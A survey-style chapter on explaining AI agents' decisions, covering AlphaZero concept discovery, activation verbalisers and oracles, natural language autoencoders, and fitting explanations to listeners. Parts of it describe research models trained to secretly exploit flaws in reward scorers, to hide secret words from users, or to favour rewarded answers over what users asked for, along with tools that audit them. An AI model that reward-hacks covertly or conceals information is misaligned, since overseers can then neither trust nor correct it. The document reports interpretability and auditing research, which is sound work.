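Of 20 participants, 19 preferred being told the missing precondition to being told only which action had failed. In another test, 48 people played a version of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, in which they had to turn on a switch before they could push. They got an explanation whenever they tried something impossible. Those who were told the missing precondition finished in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for those who were shown a map of the parts of the screen that an AI agent would supposedly focus on.

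However, these players were learning the rules of the game, which points to a limit of the method. The method explains whatever model it samples from, and in the experiments it sampled from the games themselves. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the agent makes sound decisions according to the model, so a fact about the model is also a reason for the agent. That assumption is fine for a planner, but a trained policy may not work this way. In Pong, the same procedure could find that moving down loses the point when the ball is high, but this is true whether the agent follows the ball or its opponent's paddle. To explain the policy, a builder would have to sample the policy's choices instead and look for concepts that are present whenever it moves up.

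### Chess engines and their commentators

Chess players have names for many ideas, such as a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the activity inside its network. *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024) builds on this kind of result by extracting the concepts a chess model focuses on and giving the most important ones to a language model that writes commentary.

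Even an overseer that knows the right concept may describe it badly. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) tested descriptions by whether a player could follow them. For each of 100 chess puzzles, they used the engine Stockfish to find the best move after each of the opponent's three strongest replies, and repeated this until the puzzle ended. One language model described this tree of moves in prose, and another tried to solve the puzzle using the description. At each of the opponent's turns, the researchers tried up to three replies and continued with the one that the player handled worst. Even a well-written description would therefore score badly if it covered only the most likely replies.

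The descriptions helped, but usually less than the raw tree did. They typically added little when the writer had only a list of the puzzle's themes, such as "fork". The themes were accurate but didn't identify which move to play, so the writer had to fill in the moves from its own knowledge of chess, which was much less reliable. An overseer can therefore start with a concept that applies to the agent's move and still project most of the explanation onto the agent.

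Putting an engine's output into words also loses information before the commentator starts. In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent*, S I, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave one copy of a language model a text summary of a chess network's output, which listed the top moves with a probability and a value for each. A second copy received the same summary and 32 vectors derived from the network's internal state. After the same training, the first copy scored 0.40 for commentary on whole games and the second scored 0.75. Skilled players preferred the second copy's commentary in 72.2% of 180 judgments and rated it 1.7 points higher for insight and 1.1 points higher for accuracy.

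The extra information probably came from the chess network, because performance fell most of the way back when the researchers shuffled the vectors. But these scores measure the quality of the commentary, and nobody checked whether the commentary gave the network's reasons for its moves.

Bhaskar and colleagues' model, QUEEN, illustrates this problem because it chooses its own moves. It plays at a rating of about 2697, close to the grandmaster median on the same scale, and explains each move. It gets its understanding of the board from Leela, but in 1,000 positions with at least five good moves, it chose a different move from Leela 538 times. Bhaskar and colleagues welcome this because it suggests that QUEEN isn't just copying Leela's move and making up a justification. That is reasonable if the aim is to teach chess, but someone who wants to know why Leela made a move can't find out from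 a model that would often have chosen a different one.

QUEEN also shows that playing well and naming ideas well are different skills. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general language model, gave QUEEN 2.76 out of 5 for using chess concepts correctly and gave itself 3.61, although its chess rating is more than 600 points lower. The scores may be biased in GPT-5.6 Sol's favour. Bhaskar and colleagues think QUEEN scored lower because its training improves its analysis of moves but can't teach it to describe patterns it has never seen described.

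### Concepts that nobody has named

All of these commentators use words that chess players already had. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for ideas that chess players did not have.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it chose with weaker ones it had considered, and looked for a pattern of activity in the network that was stronger in the chosen one. They represent the pattern as a vector v. If z⁺ₜ is the network's activity t moves into the chosen continuation, and z⁻ₜ is its activity t moves into a weaker one, then v has to satisfy

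v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

Each product measures how strongly the pattern is present. If the concept is about preventing something, the inequality is reversed. Many vectors may meet these conditions, so the method favours those with few non-zero entries, on the grounds that a concept should contain nothing irrelevant. The positions came from games in which a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so the concepts were probably ones that AlphaZero had learned late in its training.

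To find the useful vectors, Schut and colleagues collected positions that fit each one and used them to train an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in such positions. They kept a concept if this early version then did better on new positions of the same kind, and better than it did after training on random positions. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts. A second check removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2% of the original set. It removed concepts that patterns from human games could explain about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games.

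The researchers then tried to teach some of the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. The first grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move on 0 of 12 puzzles before studying the solutions and 5 of 12 afterwards. The second went from 4 to 7 of 12, the third from 3 to 5 of 12, and the fourth from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Overall, they chose AlphaZero's move on 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after. Scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

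In one puzzle, the grandmaster played the natural move, developing a bishop to a good square. AlphaZero first sends the bishop two squares further, where it provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then brings the bishop back to the natural square. This takes an extra move, but the advanced pawn weakens Black's king. A few moves later, White can sacrifice the queen and come out ahead, whereas the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn move. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the next four.

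The result is encouraging, but the study was small. The puzzles varied in difficulty, and no comparison group studied unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves, although they think such experienced players already do this. The scores may also understate what the grandmasters learned. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the second set of puzzles and then chose another.

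It is also not certain that the new concepts are AlphaZero's reasons. In an experiment described in the earlier version, the researchers strengthened a pattern inside the network, and AlphaZero could then solve more puzzles of the matching type. This is good evidence that a pattern affects the choice of move, but the experiment used strategic themes that people already knew. For the new concepts, the evidence is that the pattern correlates with AlphaZero's choices and that a student can learn from the examples.

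Schut and colleagues did not try to put the concepts into words for the grandmasters. They give readers some rough descriptions, such as moving pieces dynamically across the whole board, but warn that these are oversimplified. Any description in existing words will make a new concept sound like an old one. "Provoke a weakness" is a fair summary of the bishop move, but grandmasters have long known how to provoke weaknesses, and that knowledge hadn't led this grandmaster to AlphaZero's move.

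### What to say when no concept fits

One response is to invent a word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines have different concepts and need new words to communicate about them. A good new word would be general enough to reuse but specific enough to be precise. To demonstrate, they taught a language model two new words for human concepts, one that controls the length of its answers and one that makes them more varied. Teaching a person a word for a machine's concept is harder, because the person needs to learn the concept as well. The grandmasters' results suggest that experts, at least, can learn much of a concept from examples.

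An overseer that tests its concepts and finds that none fits should say so plainly and list the ones it tested. It can then show cases where the agent behaved in the puzzling way alongside similar cases where it didn't. If one concept nearly fits, the overseer can mention it and state how often that concept gives the wrong answer.

Suppose a scheduling program holds some deliveries until the afternoon. The overseer has tested size, distance, urgency and traffic, and none of them separates the held deliveries from the others. The overseer could tell the manager this, show six deliveries of each kind, and add that distance comes closest but gives the wrong prediction about a quarter of the time. The manager still wouldn't know the reason, but may recognise a pattern in the examples that the overseer had no concept for, such as that the held deliveries go to shops that close for lunch.

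If the overseer needs a temporary name for the pattern, "pattern A" is safer than "cautious scheduling", because a manager who hears that the program is cautious will expect it to be cautious about other things too.

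## Reading the agent's internal activations

If nobody can find a pattern in the scheduling program's deliveries, the overseer could look inside the program instead. A neural network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, on the way to each choice, and whatever the choice depends on has to pass through them. An overseer that could read these activations would not have to infer the agent's reasons from its behavior.

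An overseer can read an agent's activations with a verbaliser, a language model that turns another model's activations into text. This might supply privileged information, meaning facts about a model that people can get from its internals but not from its inputs and outputs. But the verbaliser's text may instead reflect its own wide knowledge and expectations, just as GPT-4 attributed a rescue plan to an engineer who was only exploring.

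In almost all of this research the agent is itself a language model, which researchers call the target.

### How a verbaliser receives activations

A language model splits its input into tokens and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer produces a vector, or list of numbers, for every token. In the small version of Llama 3 used in much of this work, each vector has 4,096 numbers. A token's vector carries information about the tokens before it, so the last token's vector can reflect the whole input.

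A verbaliser takes these vectors as input in place of words. Two methods, Patchscopes and SelfIE, take the vector for the last token of the target's input, insert it into a prompt such as "The name of the city is", and have the verbaliser complete the prompt. This needs no training if the verbaliser is a copy of the target. Another method, latent interpretation tuning, inserts the vectors for every token and fine-tunes the verbaliser to answer questions about them. In all three methods, the verbaliser receives the vectors but not the text that produced them.

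### Questions that the input already answers

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) began with the questions that earlier researchers had used to test verbalisers. For example, the target reads a phrase that mentions a country, and the verbaliser has to name the country's currency. Li and colleagues asked an ordinary copy of the model the same questions, giving it the phrase but no activations.

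On Llama 3, the ordinary copy and the tuned verbaliser were each right 64% of the time, averaged over six kinds of question, and Patchscopes was right 38% of the time. On Ministral, the ordinary copy scored 68%, the tuned verbaliser 61% and Patchscopes 27%.

This control shows that a high score on these questions is no evidence that the verbalisers read the target's knowledge, since anyone with the input could score as well, though it doesn't rule out that they did read it.

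The verbaliser never saw the input text, but it could have reconstructed it from the target's activations. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to do this. Its reconstructions were almost word for word when it had the vectors for every token, but with only the last vector they kept the general shape and lost the details. For example, a team "moving into Pizza Hut Park" became a team moving to the Emirates Stadium. An ordinary copy of Llama 3 that answered from the full reconstructions did about as well as the tuned verbaliser. Researchers call it text inversion when a verbaliser recovers the words and then answers from its own general knowledge.

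### People who do not exist

Li and colleagues invented 72 people to separate the target's knowledge from the verbaliser's. Each person had a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They fine-tuned a target on 500 short biographies and interviews about each person. Then they gave the target only the sentence "My name is [person's name]" and asked the verbaliser about that person.

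The data has three versions: one in which the traits fit the names, one in which the traits are shuffled among the people, and one in which both the names and the traits are made up. These results are for country of origin.

| What the target learned | Example | Model with the text only | Tuned verbaliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traits that fit the name | Mohammad Aziz, Pakistan | 36% | 72% |
| Shuffled traits | Mohammad Aziz, France | 2% | 3% |
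| Fantasy names and traits | Gravos Brixuna, Veloria | 0% | 0% |

The verbaliser could have reached 72% by recovering the name and guessing a country to match, so the score does not establish that it read the country from the activations. The text-only model scored half as much, partly because it tended to ramble and only the first 20 tokens of an answer counted. With shuffling, reading and guessing give different answers, and the verbaliser's accuracy fell sharply.

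Li and colleagues also compared the verbaliser's answers about the shuffled people with the countries that fit their names, and 94% matched. When the target had learned that someone called Mohammad Aziz came from France, the verbaliser still usually gave the sort of country that the name suggests, which is a clear case of projection.

Patchscopes scored zero on the fantasy data, where invented names such as "Zephyrball" rule out lucky guesses. On the shuffled data, where guessing is possible, it named the right sport 24% of the time and the right board game 27% of the time. The researchers insert the vector at every layer of the verbaliser in turn and count a hit if any of the answers is right, so Patchscopes gets many attempts at each question. An ordinary model with as many attempts and no activations scored 19% on both.

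The answer may not have been in the activations for the verbalisers to read. The target had learned the fantasy facts, since it completed sentences about where people were from with 86% accuracy, but its activations on "My name is" need not have encoded the person's country. To check, Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier, or probe, on activations from a larger fantasy dataset with at most ten possible answers per trait. The probe was right 18% to 38% of the time, while random guessing among ten answers would be right 10% of the time. So the activations probably held some of the information, but not much of it in a form that a simple probe could find.

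The objection accounts for the zero but not the 94%, because a verbaliser that detected nothing about a country in the activations should have reported that it could not identify one.

### A verbaliser that knows more than its target

Verbalisers may fail only because they lack the target's knowledge. When Li and colleagues taught the verbaliser about the fantasy world too, its accuracy rose from zero to between 15% and 33%, depending on the trait.

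They then reversed the arrangement, training the verbaliser on the fantasy world and using an ordinary Llama 3 with no such training as the target. A faithful verbaliser would have scored zero, since the activations contained no fantasy facts. The tuned verbaliser scored between 12% (for country) and 45% (for food), averaging 27% over the six traits, compared with 24% when the target had been trained on the facts. With so few possible answers, many of these hits may have been due to chance. But even a chance answer of "Veloria" must have come from the verbaliser, because the target had never been exposed to the word.

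In this control, extra knowledge made the verbaliser's answers more accurate whether or not the target shared it, so accuracy alone can't show whether the answers contain the target's knowledge or the verbaliser's. Likewise, if an overseer understands Pong very well, its accurate answers about an agent may reflect its own knowledge of the game rather than the agent's.

The wording of the question can also bias the answer. When the researchers added a wrong suggestion, such as "it must be" followed by the wrong country, accuracy fell, and it fell most for the tuned verbaliser. An operator who asks whether the robot is tucking its arm to protect the furniture should therefore give less weight to a "yes".

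### Activations from an unrelated model

So far the verbaliser has been a copy of the target, or close to one. Li and colleagues also trained Ministral to verbalise Llama 3's activations. Accuracy fell from 79% with a Llama 3 verbaliser to 0% with Ministral on the currency questions, and from 84% to 20% on questions about which sport an athlete plays. Ministral's answers were still fluent. Given activations from a phrase about paella and the Balearic Islands, it answered that the dish came from Japan.

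Li and colleagues warn that they may not have trained Ministral well enough, and later work suggests their caution was right. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) adds an adapter, a small trained network that converts one model's vectors into a form another model can use. The adapter first learns to reconstruct the target's input text, then trains further on questions about that text. With an adapter for each target, a Qwen model described Llama 3's activations nearly as well as Llama 3 did, so reading across families is possible. But the questions concern things like a person's profession or the gist of a passage, which text inversion can answer, and the paper describes the output as a readout of information, not a causal explanation.

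These experiments tested only language models, so any conclusion about other kinds of agents is an inference. Llama 3 and Ministral are more similar to each other than to a Pong network. Both learned from large amounts of text, yet translating between them still took a good deal of training. Translating from a network that learned from pixels and a score would presumably take more.

It is also harder to choose training data for the adapter. A language model's input is text, so every activation already comes with a correct description. For Pong, somebody would have to write descriptions of the screens, and an adapter trained on those would learn to describe screens. It might accurately report that the ball is high even if the agent only follows its opponent's paddle, because the whole screen passes into the network and the ball's height could be present in the activations anyway.

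Such a connection can still carry useful information, as it did for the commentator that received vectors from a chess network.

A builder could test a Pong verbaliser on two agents, one that follows the ball and one that follows the paddle. Both agents would process the same screen, and the verbaliser would receive each agent's activations in turn. If it gave the same account both times, it would be describing the screen rather than what each agent was following. A verbaliser is more likely to work for a specialist made by fine-tuning a language model, because the builder could start the verbaliser from a copy of the same model.

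### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalisers on more varied material, because earlier researchers had trained and tested them only on narrow tasks. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target that answers free-form questions about activations. Its million or so training examples include questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the words just before or after the activations. The oracle adds each activation v to its own internal vector h at a placeholder token, after scaling it to the same length:

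h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on the original model's activations and then applied it to copies that had learned something new. The oracle's training didn't include the new facts, so its answers can't come from having memorized them. On their version of the shuffled people test, oracles for three open models named the right trait about 14% of the time, versus about 5% for untrained copies. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

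So oracles do better on this control than the tuned verbaliser, though most of their answers are still wrong. Some of the gain from 5% to 14% could come from learning to give short, sensible guesses. Feeding the trained oracle another person's activations would show how much.

The researchers also tested whether the oracles could extract secrets. In a game called Taboo, each target had learned to help users guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best rival method that looked inside the model. But on one of the three kinds of secret tested, the best method overall didn't use activations. It had the model complete a sentence that began with something like "The secret is".

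Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the published oracles more severely in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. They collected 54 snippets, such as "No, because it's a", that a model had written both when a maths problem was complete and when it lacked a necessary fact. The oracle gave both versions the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases, and it never identified the missing fact. Such bland snippets may carry little trace of the problem. But the oracle also reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing, which looks like a bias in the oracle.

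In another test, the oracle had to read the answer to a sum from the model's activations before the model wrote it. It gave 10 and 12 for every problem, including one whose answer was −8,369. When the researchers asked what Chinese models were concealing about censored topics, the oracle, which had learned about those topics in its own original training, sometimes revealed more without any activations than with them.

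*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference paper from this work, recommends two standard checks for future oracles, which are testing them on tasks that text inversion can't solve and running them with the activations removed. The second check takes so little effort that builders should always run it.

The oracles did pass one hard test. Jakkli and colleagues nudged a model's internal state towards pirate talk, too weakly to change its writing noticeably. A language model that read the output found nothing unusual, but the oracle detected the change. This is privileged information in the strict sense, though it is not very useful.

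Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) then improved the training in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, mainly by writing questions that the nearby text doesn't answer. Their oracles were less vague but still made things up frequently. One remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep the answer only if at least eight of the answers agree. On secret words, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but discarded about four fifths of the cases.

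Keeping only the claims that a verbaliser repeats across attempts works well for an auditor who would rather have no explanation than a false one. But this only removes errors that vary between attempts. A verbaliser that associates the name Mohammad Aziz with Pakistan would probably mention Pakistan on every attempt.

### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle learns from questions whose answers somebody already has. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed that requirement. Their system, from the AI company Anthropic, pairs a verbaliser with a reconstructor. The verbaliser writes a text z about an activation h, and the reconstructor R turns the text back into an activation. Training reduces the average of

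‖h − R(z)‖²

so the text has to contain enough information to rebuild the activation. The finished systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

Untrained verbalisers produced nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first taught them to imitate summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had asked Opus to read a passage and imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of it. The verbalisers therefore started from one model's expectations about another, which the researchers acknowledge introduces unknown biases.

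The resulting explanations often include false details about the input, such as naming a specific historical source that the text never mentions. Themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. These rules of thumb come from claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text, unlike claims about the model's thinking.

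The researchers best address this problem by intervening on the model's activations. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation suggested that it planned to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the explanation to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The model then often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", although the method worked only about half the time.

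In a second experiment, the model had learned from its instructions that even numbers earn a reward, and gave even numbers to users who asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made the model give odd numbers more often. This experiment is more convincing than the first because the edit didn't mention odd numbers. Such an edit shows that the content of the explanation affects the model's choice, which a description of a Pong screen would not show.

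Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used an autoencoder to audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The model had learned about flaws in the systems that score AI answers from fake documents attributed to an Oxford research group, and had then learned to exploit those flaws in secret. Auditing agents that used the autoencoder could identify the root cause without seeing any training data, and some explanations named the Oxford study.

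This is impressive, but the verbaliser began as a copy of the model under audit, so it could have recalled the fake documents from its own memory instead of reading the activations. Li and colleagues' reversed experiment shows why that matters. Autoencoders trained on a later layer never mentioned the scoring systems, although they would have had the same memory to draw on, which suggests that the verbaliser did read the activations. The difference hardly matters to the auditor, who wants to learn the secret by any means, but it matters a great deal to an overseer whose knowledge differs from the agent's.

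Verbalisers can also find secrets that they could not have remembered. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied them unchanged to fine-tuned copies that each concealed the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The explanations named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions, though some of these successes may have come from hints the copies gave about the word. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this problem by combining the activations of three words into a vector that should point to a fourth, as in an analogy. Its controls indicate that the verbaliser got the fourth word from the combined vector and not by association with the other three.

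### Identifying an activation without describing it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that an autoencoder's description of an activation can contain enough information to identify the activation while being wrong about what it does. Training rewards a description when the activation can be reconstructed from it, but doesn't check whether the description is true.

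Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the gap on one published autoencoder, using the autoencoder's own reconstructor as the judge. In all 320 comparisons, the judge ranked the explanation of the right activation above an explanation of an activation from another conversation. When the alternative was a copy of the right explanation with one claim made false, the judge ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases, that result is compatible with chance (50%).

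The false claims concerned the conversation, which should be the easiest kind to catch. Claims about the target's reasons went untested.

In Pong, for example, this could mislead an overseer. The opponent's paddle stays level with the ball, so a reconstructor given the text "the ball is high" could very accurately rebuild the activations of an agent that follows the paddle. Training would reward that text even though the agent wasn't following the ball.

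### Does it help to share a model with the agent?

If a different model reads an agent's activations badly, the best explainer may be the agent itself or a copy of it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tested this by fine-tuning various models to predict what a target model's internal features respond to, and what happens when researchers replace some of its activations or remove part of its input. Researchers can check these predictions by experiment, so they can score an explainer on its accuracy about the target rather than on how sensible its explanation sounds.

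A copy of the target gave better explanations than other models did, even when the other models were more capable. Explainers also did better the more they resembled the target. This is discouraging for overseers, because a general language model is used for its greater knowledge, and here greater ability didn't make up for being a different model from the agent.

Sharing a model with the agent can also make an oracle less accurate. *When activation oracles learn not to read* reports that an oracle built on top of a model that hides a word is very poor at recovering that word. The oracle probably inherits the model's training not to say it. A copy of the agent may have the agent's blind spots, so a builder who suspects concealment should also try an oracle built on the original model.

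Making a choice also doesn't guarantee that a model understands it. In a test reported at the EMNLP conference in 2025, seven language models made predictions from small tables of data, such as whether a patient was at high risk of heart disease. The researchers collected each model's prediction for every possible row, so they knew exactly where its answers changed. Then they asked the model what would have to be different for it to give the other answer.

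By default, the models suggested changes that reversed the prediction but were far larger than necessary. If a blood pressure of 110 would be enough to make the prediction "low risk", an answer of 80 is correct but gives very little information about how the model decides. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually suggested one too small to change the prediction. A doctor who relied on that answer might prescribe a drug to lower the patient's blood pressure slightly without changing the predicted risk.

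The strongest models in the test did only slightly better than the weakest. Current models may well do better, but the researchers' explanation would still apply. They suggest that ordinary training teaches a model about the world but puts little pressure on it to learn about itself. The models that explained their own computations well had been trained specifically to do so, using the results of experiments on them.

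An overseer could train in the same way on an agent that it doesn't resemble. For the Pong agent, researchers would hide the ball in some games, freeze the opponent's paddle in others, and switch off parts of the agent's network in others, recording how its moves changed each time. The overseer would then learn to predict those changes from the agent's activations. Like any unrelated model, it would start at a disadvantage, but every correction to its predictions would be based on what the agent actually did.

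## Fitting the explanation to the listener

An overseer with a complete and accurate account of an agent has to decide how much of it to pass on. In one planning task used to test explanations, a parent chooses among 19 family activities that don't all fit into one day, and 224 sets of activities clash. A list of all 224 would be accurate, but hardly anyone would read it. A parent who asks why there is no time for the hairdresser needs to hear about one or two of the clashes.

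To shorten an account, the overseer has to choose which facts to mention, in what order and in how much detail. The right choices depend on what the listener already believes, which the overseer usually has to guess.

### One robot and two listeners

The Fetch tucks its arm because moving requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso, and tucking provides both. Suppose a novice and a technician ask about the tuck. The novice knows none of this and expects the robot to drive straight off. The technician knows that the torso has to be down but thinks that only the separate "crouch" action lowers it, and so expects the robot's plan to fail. If every action costs 1, as before, the two need different explanations.

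| What they hear | Novice | Technician |
|---|---|---|
| Moving requires a tucked arm | The plan makes sense | Thinks the robot must tuck and crouch, so the plan should still fail |
| Tucking the arm lowers the torso | Sees no need to lower the torso, so the tuck looks wasteful | The plan makes sense |
| Both statements | The plan makes sense | The plan makes sense |

Each of the two listeners needs only one statement, but they need different ones. An overseer that has to address both listeners, or doesn't know which one it is addressing, needs to give both statements.

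Sreedharan and colleagues call an explanation conformant if it works for every model the listener might have. They also define an explanation's robustness, which is the total probability of the listener models in which it works:

R(E) = sum of P(m) over every possible listener model m in which E makes the plan optimal

If the overseer thinks there is a 70% chance that the listener is the novice and a 30% chance that the listener is the technician, the statement about the tucked arm has a robustness of 0.7 and the pair has a robustness of 1.

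The number of possible listeners doubles with every uncertain fact. In the book's search-and-rescue example, a commander may be wrong about two paths, about whether the robot can use its hands, and about whether clearing rubble takes hands, which makes 16 possible commanders. Sreedharan and colleagues build only two models instead of checking all 16. One is the most permissive model the commander could have, in which actions require as little and achieve as much as possible, and the other is the strictest. If the robot's plan is optimal in the permissive model and works in the strict one, it is optimal in all 16, because no rival plan can do better in any of them than it does in the permissive model.

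A conformant explanation may repeat what the listener already knows. The explanation for the commander has three statements, and the commander already knows one of them, that clearing rubble takes hands. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that such repetition can annoy people and lower their trust in the robot.

Separate displays can get around the problem when there are several listeners. The book describes a planning aid for fire commanders who work together but may each have private information. The aid computes one explanation for the whole group, then uses augmented-reality headsets to show each commander only the parts that are new to them and not private to someone else.

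### Asking before explaining

An overseer can also ask a question before explaining, such as whether the commander knows that a certain path has collapsed. If the commander already knows, the robot's plan is optimal in every model the commander might have, so it needs no explanation.

To decide whether a question is worth asking, Sreedharan and colleagues weigh the explanations that would follow each answer. If a and b are their costs, the value to minimise is

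min(a, b) + γ · max(a, b)

Suppose one answer to a question would leave nothing to explain and the other would leave three statements to give. With γ = 1 the total is 3, no better than giving the three statements immediately, so the search would skip the question. With γ = 0.5 the total is 1.5, and the question looks worthwhile. A quicker method is to guess what the listener believes, find an explanation that would work if the guess were right, and then ask the listener to confirm the guess.

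The wording of the question matters more than the formula suggests. The book's sample question is whether the commander is aware that the path has collapsed, which reveals the collapse to a commander who wasn't aware of it. The same problem could arise with the Fetch. If the overseer asks the novice, "Did you know that the torso has to be down?", the novice learns what the technician knows, and the statement that would have satisfied the novice before the question no longer works. A safer question is "What do you think the robot has to do before it drives?"

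### How much detail

When the overseer knows very little about the listener, it can start from a simplified version of the agent's model and add detail only on request. Sreedharan and colleagues leave out whole groups of facts, such as everything about the positions of the arm and torso. This leaves fewer conditions for a plan to meet, so any plan that works in the full model also works in the simplified one. If the listener then asks why the robot didn't do something else, the explainer restores only the facts needed to rule that alternative out. For someone who asks why the Fetch didn't drive with its arm out, the explainer restores the facts about the arm and still leaves out those about the torso.

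This works well for listeners with gaps in their knowledge but less well for those with false beliefs, because they may also think the agent's own plan is impossible. The technician has false beliefs and would need a way to ask about a particular step.

Even an overseer that knew the listener's model exactly could misjudge whether to explain. In *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017), 27 people reviewed a robot's routes on a map in a mock search mission. About a third of the time, they asked for an explanation of a route that was already optimal on their own map. Presumably they couldn't tell the route was optimal, and needed help with the reasoning more than new facts.

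### Order and timing

*Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (Zhang and Zakershahrak, 2019) shows how a true explanation can fail when its parts come in the wrong order. Amy suggests a trip to an outlet mall. Monica replies that her car is ready, then that the rain will stop soon, and only then that it's a holiday and the shops are closed. The first two remarks make Amy keener on the trip, which she then has to drop.

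Zhang and Zakershahrak measure the effort of following an explanation by how much the listener's best plan changes at each step. One version adds up the changes in its cost:

effort = sum of |C_min(Mᵢ) − C_min(Mᵢ₋₁)|

Here Mᵢ is the listener's model after i statements. In the paper's example, going to the mall costs 5, or 1 with a car and dry weather, and going to the park costs 10, or 9 under the same conditions. In Monica's order, the cost of Amy's best plan falls from 5 to 1 and then rises to 9, a total change of 12. If Monica mentions the holiday first, the cost rises from 5 to 10 and then falls to 9, a total change of 6.

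*Order Matters* (Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea on people. Participants chose the order in which to tell someone trapped in a damaged building about changes to the building. A model trained on some of these choices matched 23 of 27 responses to new scenarios. It relied heavily on how much each statement would change the trapped person's plan.

In a second experiment, other participants received warnings about dangerous spots in a maze and had to find the way out. With the learned order, 26 of 27 found the correct route, compared with 41 of 48 with a random order and 8 of 12 with warnings ordered by distance from the start. The learned order also had the lowest workload score (42, against 52 and 58). The workload result is stronger, because the difference between 26 of 27 and 41 of 48 could easily arise by chance. The researchers also discarded almost half of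 the responses, including those from people who ran out of time, who may have been the people a bad order had confused.

An overseer can also give an explanation in parts while the agent works. In *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019) had people supervise a simulated Mars rover while also solving puzzles. The supervisors had to flag questionable actions, and two of the rover's 30 actions were random ones the researchers had inserted. The supervisors' introduction to the rover left out some facts, such as its limited storage and the need to calibrate its camera, so some sensible actions also looked odd.

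One group heard all the missing facts at the start, and another heard them in pieces at regular intervals. For the other three groups, the system gave each fact when the rover was about to do something the supervisor wouldn't otherwise expect. These three versions differed in how much of the plan had to make sense at each point: everything so far, only the next action, or everything so far according to any one of the supervisor's equally good plans.

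| When people heard the facts | Accuracy | Actions flagged (2 were wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 80% | 7.3 |
| At regular intervals | 75% | 8.8 |
| As needed (three versions) | 85–87% | 4.9–5.3 |

The pieces of the explanation had to arrive when they were relevant. The group that heard them at regular intervals did worse than the group that heard the whole explanation at once. These figures come from 94 of 150 recruits, because the researchers excluded people who missed the inserted actions. Excluding them could have hidden a serious side effect if well-timed explanations made people too trusting to notice real mistakes. There is no sign of this, because each group of 30 lost a similar number of people, between 10 and 12.

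This kind of timing is easy when a robot works slowly in view of its supervisor. But a listener who must approve a plan before it starts needs the facts in advance, so the explainer can adjust only their order.

### When the listener may be right

All these methods bring the listener's model closer to the agent's, but the listener sometimes knows better. Another system in Sreedharan and colleagues' book suggests plans to a fire commander and lets the commander reject parts of an explanation. In one case, the system's plan includes alerting the fire chief before sending out either rescuers or big engines. The commander accepts this for the rescuers but not for the engines, so the system corrects its model and plans again.

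*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that doesn't assume in advance whether the person or the robot is right. The two work on a shared task, each with incomplete facts. A conversation starts when the person interrupts or when the robot notices the person doing something it didn't expect. A language model reads what the person says and works out which side is missing which fact. If the robot is missing the fact, another language model updates the robot's planning model. If the person is missing it, the robot states the fact and asks the person to repeat it back.

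The process ends when each side can predict the other well enough:

d(π_H(R), π_R) < ε and d(π_R(H), π_H) < ε

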